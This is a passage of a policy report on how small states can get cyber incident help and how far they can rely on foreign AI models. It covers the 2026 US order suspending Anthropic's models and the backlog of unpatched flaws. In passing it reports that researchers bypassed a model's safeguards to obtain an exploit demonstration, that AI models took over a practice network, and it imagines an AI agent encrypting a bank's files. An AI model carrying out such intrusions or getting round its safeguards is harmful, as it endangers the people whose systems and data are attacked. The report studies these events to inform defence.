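Costa Rica belongs to the Organization of American States, which runs CSIRTAmericas, a network for the region's response teams. In their account of the rescue, Lostri and Wood name three governments and two companies but not the network. Vanuatu and Tonga belong to the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON), along with Australia and New Zealand, but Australia sent its specialists under its own arrangements with each country. AfricaCERT is a non-profit forum for African response teams, but the partners named in Ghana's response in November 2026 were all Ghanaian. Albania and Montenegro are outside the EU, so they were not members of its CSIRTs Network. France helped Montenegro directly.

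This is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks. Journalists report on response teams that fly in, but not on ransomware attacks that failed because a neighbour had sent a warning. Networks also mostly lack the means to send people. ASEAN's regional CERT costs about $1 million a year, as much as two missions like the one to RECOPE. It would therefore be unfair to judge such a body by how many emergencies it has ended.

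ENISA warned in November 2026 that poor coordination and late information sharing weaken the EU's response to attacks, according to *Ciberataques en Europa* (Valdez, 2026). Members can fairly expect a network to send warnings on time, and the EU's should do this well because its members are rich and the law requires them to have response teams.

In November, intruders defaced the websites of Porto's city government and Portugal's public prosecutors. On Saturday 28 November, Czechia detected an attack on its citizens' portal for official business, and intruders replaced the home page of Andorra's police. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Czechia suspends government portals, digital ID service after cyberattack* that the same hacker name appeared in several of these attacks, though it is unclear whether the same people were responsible. Czechia and Portugal both belong to the EU's network of response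 teams, so details from Porto could have reached Prague in time to be useful. Andorra is outside the EU and would have had to rely on a friendly member to pass them on.

Latvia fared better in October, when attackers tried to use the critical PHP flaw against its systems. The deputy head of its response team knew of no successful break-in, according to nra.lv's *Jaunākā informācija par kiberuzbrukuma mēģinājumu digitālajiem resursiem* (2026). The PHP maintainers and the companies that had prepared protections in advance may deserve some of the credit.

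### Why sharing stalls

Victims often have nothing to share at first because they have misread the signs, as Vanuatu did when it blamed the weather. News of an attack can then be slow to spread within the government. Costa Rica's finance ministry was slow to tell other ministries, so Panama or Nicaragua could hardly have expected a prompt call. Four days after the science ministry learned of the attack, the government ordered central agencies to report incidents. A country can adopt such a rule before an attack at almost no cost.

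Secrecy rules cause a further delay. If the law treats the details of an incident as a state secret, a duty officer who sends them abroad risks prosecution, and so has good reason to wait for a lawyer. Secrecy rules can also delay the country receiving the information. In Ukraine, one supplier of warnings said that recipients needed approval and new equipment before they could use them, even during the war. Governments could reduce this delay by listing in advance what any officer may send or accept, such as an attacker's internet address, as long as it does not identify the victim.

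Distrust is harder to fix with a rule. A government may suspect that a neighbour's response team shares everything with the neighbour's spies, and reasonably so if the team is part of an intelligence agency. Foreign specialists who rebuild a government's network also learn a great deal about it, so accepting their help is a diplomatic choice. Vanuatu, for example, is officially neutral and has relations with both Australia and China (Connecticut Public, *The Pacific island nation of Vanuatu has been knocked offline*, 2022). A regional team paid for by several countries might be easier to accept.

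Attackers can exploit this hesitation. Raieste and colleagues argue that hostile states keep each move just deniable enough for the response to stay national and slow. Allies who wait for proof of who is responsible will often help too late, so an agreement should let a country request help because its hospital is down, without having to prove who caused the outage.

Very small teams also lack the time to read every warning they receive. Suppose a network has fifteen members and each posts two warnings a day. The island's officer receives 28 from the others, and reading them at ten minutes each takes four hours and forty minutes, most of a working day. Within a few weeks the officer will probably stop reading them. A regional secretariat that sorted the warnings by which software each member uses could cut the officer's share to two or three a day.

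Finally, one attack may hit many members at once. An Australian authority linked the group behind the Tongan attack to attempts on critical systems elsewhere in the Pacific, according to Kaniva Tonga's *Joint Australia-NZ probe identifies Roman Khubov in Tonga health ransomware attack* (2026). A large neighbour might have two teams, with each mission lasting ten days, as the one to RECOPE did. If five islands then lost their systems on the same weekend, two would get help at once, two would wait ten days and one would wait twenty. The islands could not help one another either, because each one's specialists would be busy at home.

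### What changed when companies supplied the help

Ukraine has received much more help than any small state could expect. Western governments and firms had given it over $316 million in cyber defence assistance by 2023. More than $30 million of that came through the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a group of security companies and former American officials formed shortly after Russia's 2022 invasion. Its members gave Ukrainian organisations software, warnings about attackers, training and advice.

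Companies own the tools, so they can hand them over without a long government purchase. They can also replace a service if repairing it isn't enough. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disrupted Viasat's satellite internet, and four days later SpaceX switched on Starlink there. American officials drew a similar lesson from the response in Costa Rica, where two private firms supplied part of the response team. Nathaniel Fick, then the US cyber ambassador, said many government teams can investigate an attack abroad but cannot fix what they find.

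*Assessing the Effectiveness of Cyber Defense Assistance* (Lin, Reyna and colleagues, 2024), a Columbia University study, describes the drawbacks. It draws on interviews with eleven people, including CDAC staff, company providers, Ukrainian coordinators and academics. CDAC relied on volunteers, who grew tired as the war went on, and it lacked standard procedures for working across languages and time zones. One person at CDAC thought trust between particular people mattered most. Some of the relationships behind the help dated from 2013, and a country that first meets its helpers during an attack will not have such long-standing relationships.

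CDAC also didn't have a good way to tell whether its help worked. Lin and colleagues write that Russia's cyber attacks had limited success partly because of this assistance, but this is informed opinion, since they also report that no organisation or government understood well how to assess its effects. The $30 million figure is an estimate of what the help was worth, so a licence that nobody installed could count for as much as one that stopped an attack. Some serious attacks still succeeded, including one in December 2023 in which Russian hackers disrupted the phone company Kyivstar, cutting off millions of people and affecting air raid sirens.

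The providers had not agreed on what success meant. One wanted to help Ukraine resist aggression, while another wanted to "just continue to help", a goal that almost any aid would meet. One expert thought adequately securing the whole country would take hundreds of millions of dollars, and the effort fell short by that standard.

Lin and colleagues propose 33 indicators. Some come from security software, such as how long defenders need to contain an intruder, and others come from surveys that score each kind of help from 1 to 5. About a third rely on surveys alone. Recipients may score help too highly in surveys because they could lose further help if they call it useless. Software that reports automatically avoids this problem and takes no one's time during an attack, but government and military users may not let a foreign company see the results. Even a shorter response time would not prove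 that the help caused it.

They also found that donors hesitate to pay without proof that the help works, and that the helpers cannot afford to collect proof without the donors' money. One aid expert's solution was to budget for measurement at the start of the project. For the island, a donor could agree to record when the call for help came, when the helpers gained access and when each service returned. The same records would have settled most of the disagreement about how long services in Vanuatu and Tonga were down.

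Ukraine is a poor model for the island in one respect. Companies gain publicity and experience from defending a country in a major war, and fewer would probably volunteer to help one bank with forty employees. FALCON, the US arrangement used for RECOPE, is a better model. It paid private responders from a $10 million fund, enough for about twenty missions the size of RECOPE's.

That model also depends on the donor. In July 2025 the State Department split up the bureau that ran FALCON and fired five of the eight people handling relations with particular countries and regions. One person familiar with the changes told Cybersecurity Dive it was unclear whether the rapid-response programme would stay effective. Washington had also cut funding for civilian cyber support in Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID cuts demolish cyber assistance to U.S. allies and partners*.

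### Whether outside help can replace a national team

If outside help only strengthens the capacity a country already has, the island should build its own team first, because help would achieve nothing without one. If outside help can replace a local team, the island could put most of its money into a regional team.

These emergencies suggest that small states need both outside help and some capacity of their own. Tonga is too small to keep specialists on hand for a rare disaster, so Australians restored its system. Vanuatu's government also lacked the skills and relied on Australia even more heavily, and its network came back too. But the Australians in Tonga needed the country's backups, and the Americans at RECOPE worked alongside Costa Ricans who knew the systems. Before a foreign team can help, somebody local also has to notice the attack, decide to call and let the team in.

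So pooled help can probably replace most of a national team's specialists, but not the two or three people who make the help usable. GFCE's *Lessons Learned* (2020) is consistent with this, since GFCE members found that projects work better when they build processes and infrastructure as well as skills. The island's two officers need an up-to-date list of systems, tested backups and a signed agreement with somebody who will come to help, but they don't need to know how to take apart ransomware.

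Five countries are a small sample, and the fastest recovery was from the smallest incident. If a state with no response team and no backups recovered in days, that would be good evidence against this view. If a well-staffed country recovered as slowly as Vanuatu, that would suggest the local team matters less than the quality of the backups.

### When the attack is faster than the flight

The best response time in these emergencies was about 36 hours, which was soon enough to be useful because RECOPE had backups, but far too late to stop the intruders, who had been inside for months. AI is shortening the time between the publication of a flaw and its first use. Raieste and colleagues say it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours, and ENISA has also warned that AI is reducing it, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).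 The time from break-in to damage was 14 months in Albania, and a model that can work through a whole network on its own could make it much shorter.

Suppose an AI agent enters the island bank's network at 6 p.m. on Friday and scrambles every file by midnight. Staff notice at 8 a.m. on Saturday and call for help. If the helpers match the American record, they start work at 8 p.m. on Sunday, 44 hours after the files were scrambled. They can still restore the accounts, which may save the bank, but they are too late to stop the agent from copying customers' records.

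The most useful action in the first hours is often to disconnect, and several governments did so themselves in November 2026. Reykjavík took several systems offline after it discovered an attack (Teige, 2026, *Iceland Activates Its Cyber Crisis Plan*). This came three weeks after Iceland announced its access to restricted AI models, too soon to judge whether the models helped. Andorra and Czechia also switched off government services as a precaution, and some were still down two days later. Such outages are disruptive, but a country that has practised working on paper can manage them for longer.

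Neighbours can still help at that speed if they are connected before the attack. A regional centre that watches the island's systems all night could isolate an infected machine within minutes, provided the island's government had authorised it in writing. This requires much more trust than a warning does, since the centre could disconnect the bank by mistake. The island could start by letting the centre disconnect office computers, and leave decisions about the payment system to its own officers until the centre has proved itself in exercises.

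## Can access to foreign models be relied on?

A regional centre that watched the island's systems all night would probably use a foreign AI model to sort the alarms. Iceland's response team already has access to one, and so does Ukraine. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models worldwide within hours. The shutdown is the best evidence yet of how much foreign customers can rely on such models.

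### Who got in first

Anthropic left out most governments when it first shared Claude Mythos Preview in April. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but EU officials had to judge its risks without access to it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no access, although some other American agencies did.

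Anthropic says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, lists 14 of the countries in that month's expansion. The 14 include India, Japan and New Zealand, but no country in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its advanced AI security model after a meeting with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU still had to arrange secure handling of the model, and an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

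### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

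The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, already Saturday morning in New Zealand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

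The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the technique could yield a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own case, but the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading (Christakis, *The Anthropic episode*, 2026). The order was probably an overreaction, though officials had some reason to act on a credible company's warning before checking everything.

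On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted" organisations use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

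Foreign defenders waited much longer than 18 days for Mythos 5, the stronger version. It remained limited to approved American organisations after 30 June, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission confirmed that ENISA had access on 10 September, 90 days after the order. ENISA and Anthropic had been negotiating terms since May, so the order caused only part of that delay. ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and reportedly neither did the British institute.

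### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

American export control law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The government usually sets these requirements in published rules, but the Commerce Department can also write privately to one company to require a licence for a particular transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

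The law also covers foreigners already in the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, that counts as an export to Canada (a "deemed export"), unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

If the island bank's chatbot vendor uses Fable 5, its software sends each customer's question to Anthropic with a key that identifies the vendor's account. Anthropic can tell who pays the bill and roughly where the request came from, but not the customer's citizenship. Blocking foreign locations would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners in American offices. Anthropic could not verify the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users in 90 minutes, so it had to stop serving all of them.

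It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers and never the model. The US Commerce Department advised industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a user who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on the answers. It finds this unconvincing because, under the department's own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

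An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A small state should not rely on such lawsuits, because even a strong case would probably take longer than 18 days.

Christakis disputes the claim by several French politicians that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and that export control, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, was the only strong tool they could use immediately. He is probably right, since American customers lost the models too.

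Trusted access programmes already check users' identities, and a company that knows which of its customers are foreign could obey another order like June's by cutting off only them. American firms would then have much less reason to press for a quick end to the order. When the June order ended, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

### Who lost access and who kept it

The order named only the two new models, so some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed this publicly, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Others lost out, though it is hard to say exactly who. Heise relays a report that ENISA lost its access, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) says both ENISA and NATO did. But ENISA had no active access in early June, so it most likely lost an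 offer of access.

According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), even the US National Security Agency's teams that test systems by attacking them lost access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

Allies had little influence. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The EU also held talks with Washington, because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. If Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States, could not get an exemption, the island should not expect to get one in an emergency.

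### Five ways to lose a model

A government order is the most dramatic way to lose access, and it can affect several suppliers at once. On 26 June, the day the US Commerce Department eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A country that had planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's newest would have had neither, though it could still have used GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model.

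A supplier can also choose to withdraw access. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms. Heise reports that Goldman's licence agreement rules out use in Greater China.

Perhaps more often, a company keeps the service running but changes it. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Anthropic's new filter stops more harmless requests during routine coding, and that some users complained of worse performance days after Fable 5 came back. Fable 5 also came with a rule that Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, which could conflict with a hospital's privacy obligations. After such changes, a response team may still be able to log in but no longer be able to do the work it bought the model for.

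Prices can change at short notice too. When Fable 5 returned, most subscribers could use it within their existing plans for one week, and then had to pay by use. If the island's hypothetical bill of $300 a month rose tenfold, it would pay $36,000 a year. That is almost three-quarters of a $50,000 officer's salary, and the finance ministry might well choose to fund the officer instead.

Outages are usually short, and many contracts give customers some money back for them. For an island, the worst outage may come from a broken internet cable rather than a failure at the AI company. Tonga lost its international internet cable for about five weeks after a volcanic eruption in January 2022. A break like that would cut off every model hosted abroad for about twice as long as the June order lasted.

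The fifth way is a political dispute that doesn't involve the customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and after the June order Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said events kept proving that decision right. Relations improved after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France. The dispute may have had no effect on the order, but it gave customers a warning. A government that relied on Anthropic had four months to prepare a second supplier, compared with the hour and a half that an export order may allow.

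### Fallbacks

The usual advice to sign up with several suppliers protects against the failure of one supplier, but not against Washington restricting all the American ones at once. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that in any year each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious interruption, and that there is a 5 percent chance of Washington restricting them all. With one American supplier, a small state has a 14.5 percent chance of losing its model at some point in the year (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). With two, the chance of losing both at the same time is at most about 6 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). Most of that 6 percent comes from the risk of a restriction by Washington, so a third American supplier would hardly reduce it.

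The bank and the ministries should also find out which models they use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that software may adopt the newest model automatically. Such a system could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June, while one that stayed on an older Claude model would have kept working. For most work, the cheapest precaution is to name an older model as the substitute and check that the software runs on it.

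No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that the island has already copied and runs on its own machines. The model also keeps working when the cable breaks, and its logs need not leave the country. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, sees these models as the main reason countries without their own laboratories can stay close to the best AI, and writes that open models have regularly closed the gap to the best closed ones within months. But leading companies are trying harder to stop others copying their models, so the pattern may not last.

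The gap between the best closed and open models looks small in general rankings, but those rankings are weak evidence about cyber work. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites a Stanford report in which the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent on a popular leaderboard. The Stanford report also found that AI agents' success on one cyber benchmark rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years, so that benchmark is now too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

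Anthropic's tests in June are more relevant. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration exploit. But the flaws were fairly simple, and Anthropic was trying to show that weaker models could find them, so the tests do not show that Kimi could match Mythos 5 on a long attack.

If cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimates, a model three months behind the best would have roughly 64 percent of its cyber capability, one six months behind about 41 percent, and one a year behind about 17 percent. Open-weight models have improved since June, so the island should test current ones on its own logs instead of relying on figures from the summer.

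Six months is probably tolerable for sorting alarms or explaining a suspicious file, but much less so for finding unknown flaws in complicated software. An island that rents nearly all its software mostly needs help with the first two tasks. But a good fallback for defenders also helps criminals, who can use the same models.

Running a model locally can be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory and therefore several specialised chips. If the server cost $300,000, fifteen islands could share it for $20,000 each, but a broken cable would cut most of them off from it. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card in an office computer. An island might normally use the shared server and keep the small model for when the cable fails. Someone has to replace both models every few months.

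Written continuity terms can help with the cost of an interruption, though no American company can promise to disobey its government. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day interruption under the June order was too long for the usual outage credits and may have been too short to let customers end their contracts. It recommends remedies that increase with the length of the interruption. For example, a supplier might have to tell customers within four hours, stop charging after two days, help them move to another model after ten, and let them leave without penalty after thirty. The June order would have triggered the first three. Spencer Fane also suggests requiring suppliers to confirm that no export order is pending and to report any new one. This matters because the American government told customers nothing when it imposed or lifted the controls.

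The island has no power to get such terms from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its bank may get some of them from its chatbot vendor. The bank could ask which model the chatbot uses, what would replace that model and when the vendor last tested the replacement.

Rehearsals cost less than any of these measures. Four times a year, the two officers could switch off their usual model for a day, using the local model on two of those days and no AI at all on the other two. This would take eight of their roughly 440 working days a year, or about 2 percent. If they found that they could check 200 alarms a day with the model but only 30 without it, they could decide in advance which 30 matter most, perhaps starting with the bank's payment link and the tax records. Rehearsals also maintain skills that officers are likely to lose once a model does most of the reading.

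### How much to trust the quick reversal

People who see restraint in the June episode have a reasonable case. The order covered two models that had been out for three days, older models kept working, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks. Rozenshtein noted on 15 June that both sides wanted to end the ban quickly, because a long one could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Both sides will have the same motive next time, and the industry has many foreign customers to lose.

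The case that access is fragile rests more on how the government acted than on how long the order lasted. The government reversed its mistake in 18 days, but it could make another just as quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). In its letter of 30 June, the government reserves the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes repeated changes of direction.

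The fragility case is stronger for the most capable cyber models, and the restraint case for ordinary ones. An office that used Fable 5 to draft letters lost very little. ENISA wanted Mythos 5 to look for flaws but did not get it until September, when a newer version already existed. If the island suffers one serious attack a year at a random time, the chance that it falls within an 18-day cut-off is about 5 percent, and within a 90-day cut-off about 25 percent. The real chance may be higher, since attackers who read about a cut-off can time their attacks to it.

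The episode also shows that getting access can conflict with reducing risk at the source. Small states want governments to be able to stop dangerous models, and the US government thought it was doing that. Amodei himself had argued days earlier that governments should have this power, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Small states that support such powers should ask for them to include an exemption for foreign defenders. The letter of 26 June shows how one could work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, it listed the exempt organisations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees. A regional CERT network could ask Washington to put its members on a similar list in advance, which is more realistic than fifteen islands each appealing to the White House after access is blocked.

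Until such a list exists, the island can reasonably use the strongest foreign models for any work that could wait three months, such as checking old equipment for flaws, but it should not rely on one as the bank's only overnight monitor.

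## Is the shortage one of warning or of repair?

Using a strong model to check old equipment for flaws helps a small state only if somebody then fixes what it finds. If attackers mostly get in through flaws that defenders don't know about, small states should want the strongest models as early as possible. If defenders already know of more flaws than they have the people or money to fix, a better search tool mostly adds to the backlog. The evidence so far points to a shortage of repair among organisations that run other people's software, which in a small state is nearly all of them. The case for a shortage of warning is stronger for the companies that write the software.

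### What happened to the 10,000 flaws

Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, doesn't give a total for how many they fixed. One partner, Mozilla, clearly kept up. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla employs the people who write Firefox, and most copies of the browser update themselves, so those fixes probably reached users quickly.

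Open-source software often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were only a few weeks old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later figures only partly support the first reason. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, 97 of them patched, according to Openwall (2026), a security project that runs a mailing list for maintainers. By 2 November it listed 5,087 reported flaws, 629 of them patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, so time did help. But over those 23 weeks maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released about 23 patches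 a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The true backlog is smaller than that. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are probably wrong, and maintainers may reasonably decide that some real flaws are too minor to fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also stopped counting many duplicates in November, which lowered some totals.

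Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. There are too few people to check the findings and write them up.

A maintainer's patch also has to reach the devices that use the software. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, cryptographic software used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker run a perfect imitation of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but the maker of a router that contains wolfSSL has to include the new version in its own update, and the router's owner then has to install that update. If the maker no longer issues updates, the router keeps the flaw.

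### Organisations that know and still don't patch

Verizon's latest yearly study of breaches followed more than 13,000 organisations and looked at flaws that CISA lists as already used by attackers, which are widely seen as the most urgent to fix. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the organisations fully fixed 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, before Mythos, and Verizon attributes the worse results mainly to the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

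The security company Qualys, which contributed data to the study, comes close to testing the question directly. It had more than a billion records of flaws on customers' machines, and its scanners had presumably already reported the flaws to customers. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of the cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The number of cases had grown from 296 million to 527 million, while customers were no less diligent than before. Half of the cases they closed still took nine days or less, and they closed more than in any previous year.

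The nine-day and 43-day figures probably differ because the first measures one flaw on one machine, while the second runs until a firm has fixed the flaw on its last machine. Qualys, which sells automatic repair, concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap, but the count of open cases does not depend on that conclusion.

Qualys's customers are better equipped than the island, which may not know which systems it owns. A ministry that has never listed its equipment can't tell whether a warning applies to it. That is a real shortage of knowledge, but an officer with a spreadsheet and Shadowserver's free reports can do most of the listing without a frontier model.

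### Attackers who don't wait for the patch

Better evidence for the warning side comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. It measures the average time from the release of a patch to attackers' first use of the flaw. That time was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 estimate means that, on average, attackers began using a flaw a week before its patch was released.

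Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant studied 138 flaws that attackers exploited in 2023. Attackers used 97 of them, or 70 percent, as zero-days. To prevent those attacks, someone would have had to find the flaws first, and a strong model is very good at finding flaws.

The software's maker nearly always has to write the fix, since customers like the island's bank rarely have the source code. Mandiant's figures are therefore a good argument for giving models to vendors but a weak one for giving them to customers.

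The average also describes the first attack anywhere in the world. Zero-days are valuable, so attackers have usually used them on high-value targets. Attackers first exploited the other 41 flaws in the 2023 study after the patch, most often within a month, and small banks have more often been victims at that stage. Cheap models may change this, because an attacker who can find a new flaw for a few hundred dollars has less reason to save it for a ministry in a large country.

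The shortage still seems to be one of repair. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were running widely available hacking software on cheap open models and exploiting old weaknesses faster.

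### What the agencies tell defenders to do

The Five Eyes warning of 22 June 2026 contained the five basic measures described earlier. The agencies behind it expected AI to transform attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) found the statement light on detail, which is fair, but the choice of measures is still informative because only one of the five is about patching. Exposing fewer systems and removing unsupported ones leave less to patch, while stronger logins and incident plans limit the damage when a patch comes late. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, for instance to notice unusual behaviour sooner.

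Britain's NCSC went further on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The reason was Zero Energy, a new practice network from the AI Security Institute. The institute had planted a way into its earlier networks, but this one had no planted flaw and followed many good security practices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every time.

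The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The NCSC therefore warned that the result did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought open-weight models would probably reach comparable ability during 2027.

It asked technical teams to do three things, in this order:

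1. Take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there, and for the rest be able to patch within hours, spot an intruder, and isolate and restore the system.
2. Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside.
3. Strengthen everything else with better logins, tested backups and rehearsals.

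Patching within hours sounds unrealistic when the median time is 43 days. It becomes possible only when few systems are exposed to the internet, because two officers can look after four such systems with automatic updates but not forty. New Zealand's NCSC also advises starting with a list of systems and which ones the internet can reach, and it singles out administrators' login pages as something to hide.

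Zero Energy weakens the case for repair in one respect. Its builders had done much of what the agencies recommend, but the models found a way in that nobody had planted. If finding such a way in costs an attacker $168 in 2027, fixing every known flaw will add less safety than it does now. Taking systems offline and keeping good backups should lose less of their value, because they work against undiscovered flaws.

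### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a government's computer department learns of 40 serious flaws a week in the software it runs, and its staff can fix 25. The backlog grows by 15 a week, so after ten weeks 150 flaws are open. If AI had doubled the rate of discovery to 80 a week and the staff still fixed 25, the backlog would have grown by 55 a week, to 550 after ten weeks.

If the department had retired half its software beforehand, and flaws were spread evenly across it, only 40 a week would arrive and the figure would be 150 again. To get the same result by hiring, it would have to fix 65 a week, which takes 2.6 times the staff. Retiring half would only slow the growth of the list. To stop it, the department would have to retire about 69 percent, leaving 25 new flaws a week.

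Doubling is a fairly cautious assumption. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations published in June 2026 and found more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched over a thousand flaws in October, though officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

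Supporters of model access can point out that discovery doesn't create flaws. All 80 were already in the software, so a longer list doesn't make the department less safe as long as the flaws stay secret. Once the maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and a model makes the comparison easier. An unpatched machine is then in more danger than before the discovery. Faster discovery therefore helps organisations that patch quickly and can hurt those that don't.

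### What AI can repair

AI can also write the fixes. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, finds flaws and proposes patches. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week in the open-source programme. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for a volunteer. The patch count doesn't show how many fixes later caused trouble, but the comparison suggests that getting permission to change code now takes longer than writing the patch.

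Opus 4.7 was a public model at the time, so a government that wants AI for repairs doesn't need a place in a restricted programme. That weakens this part of the case for access.

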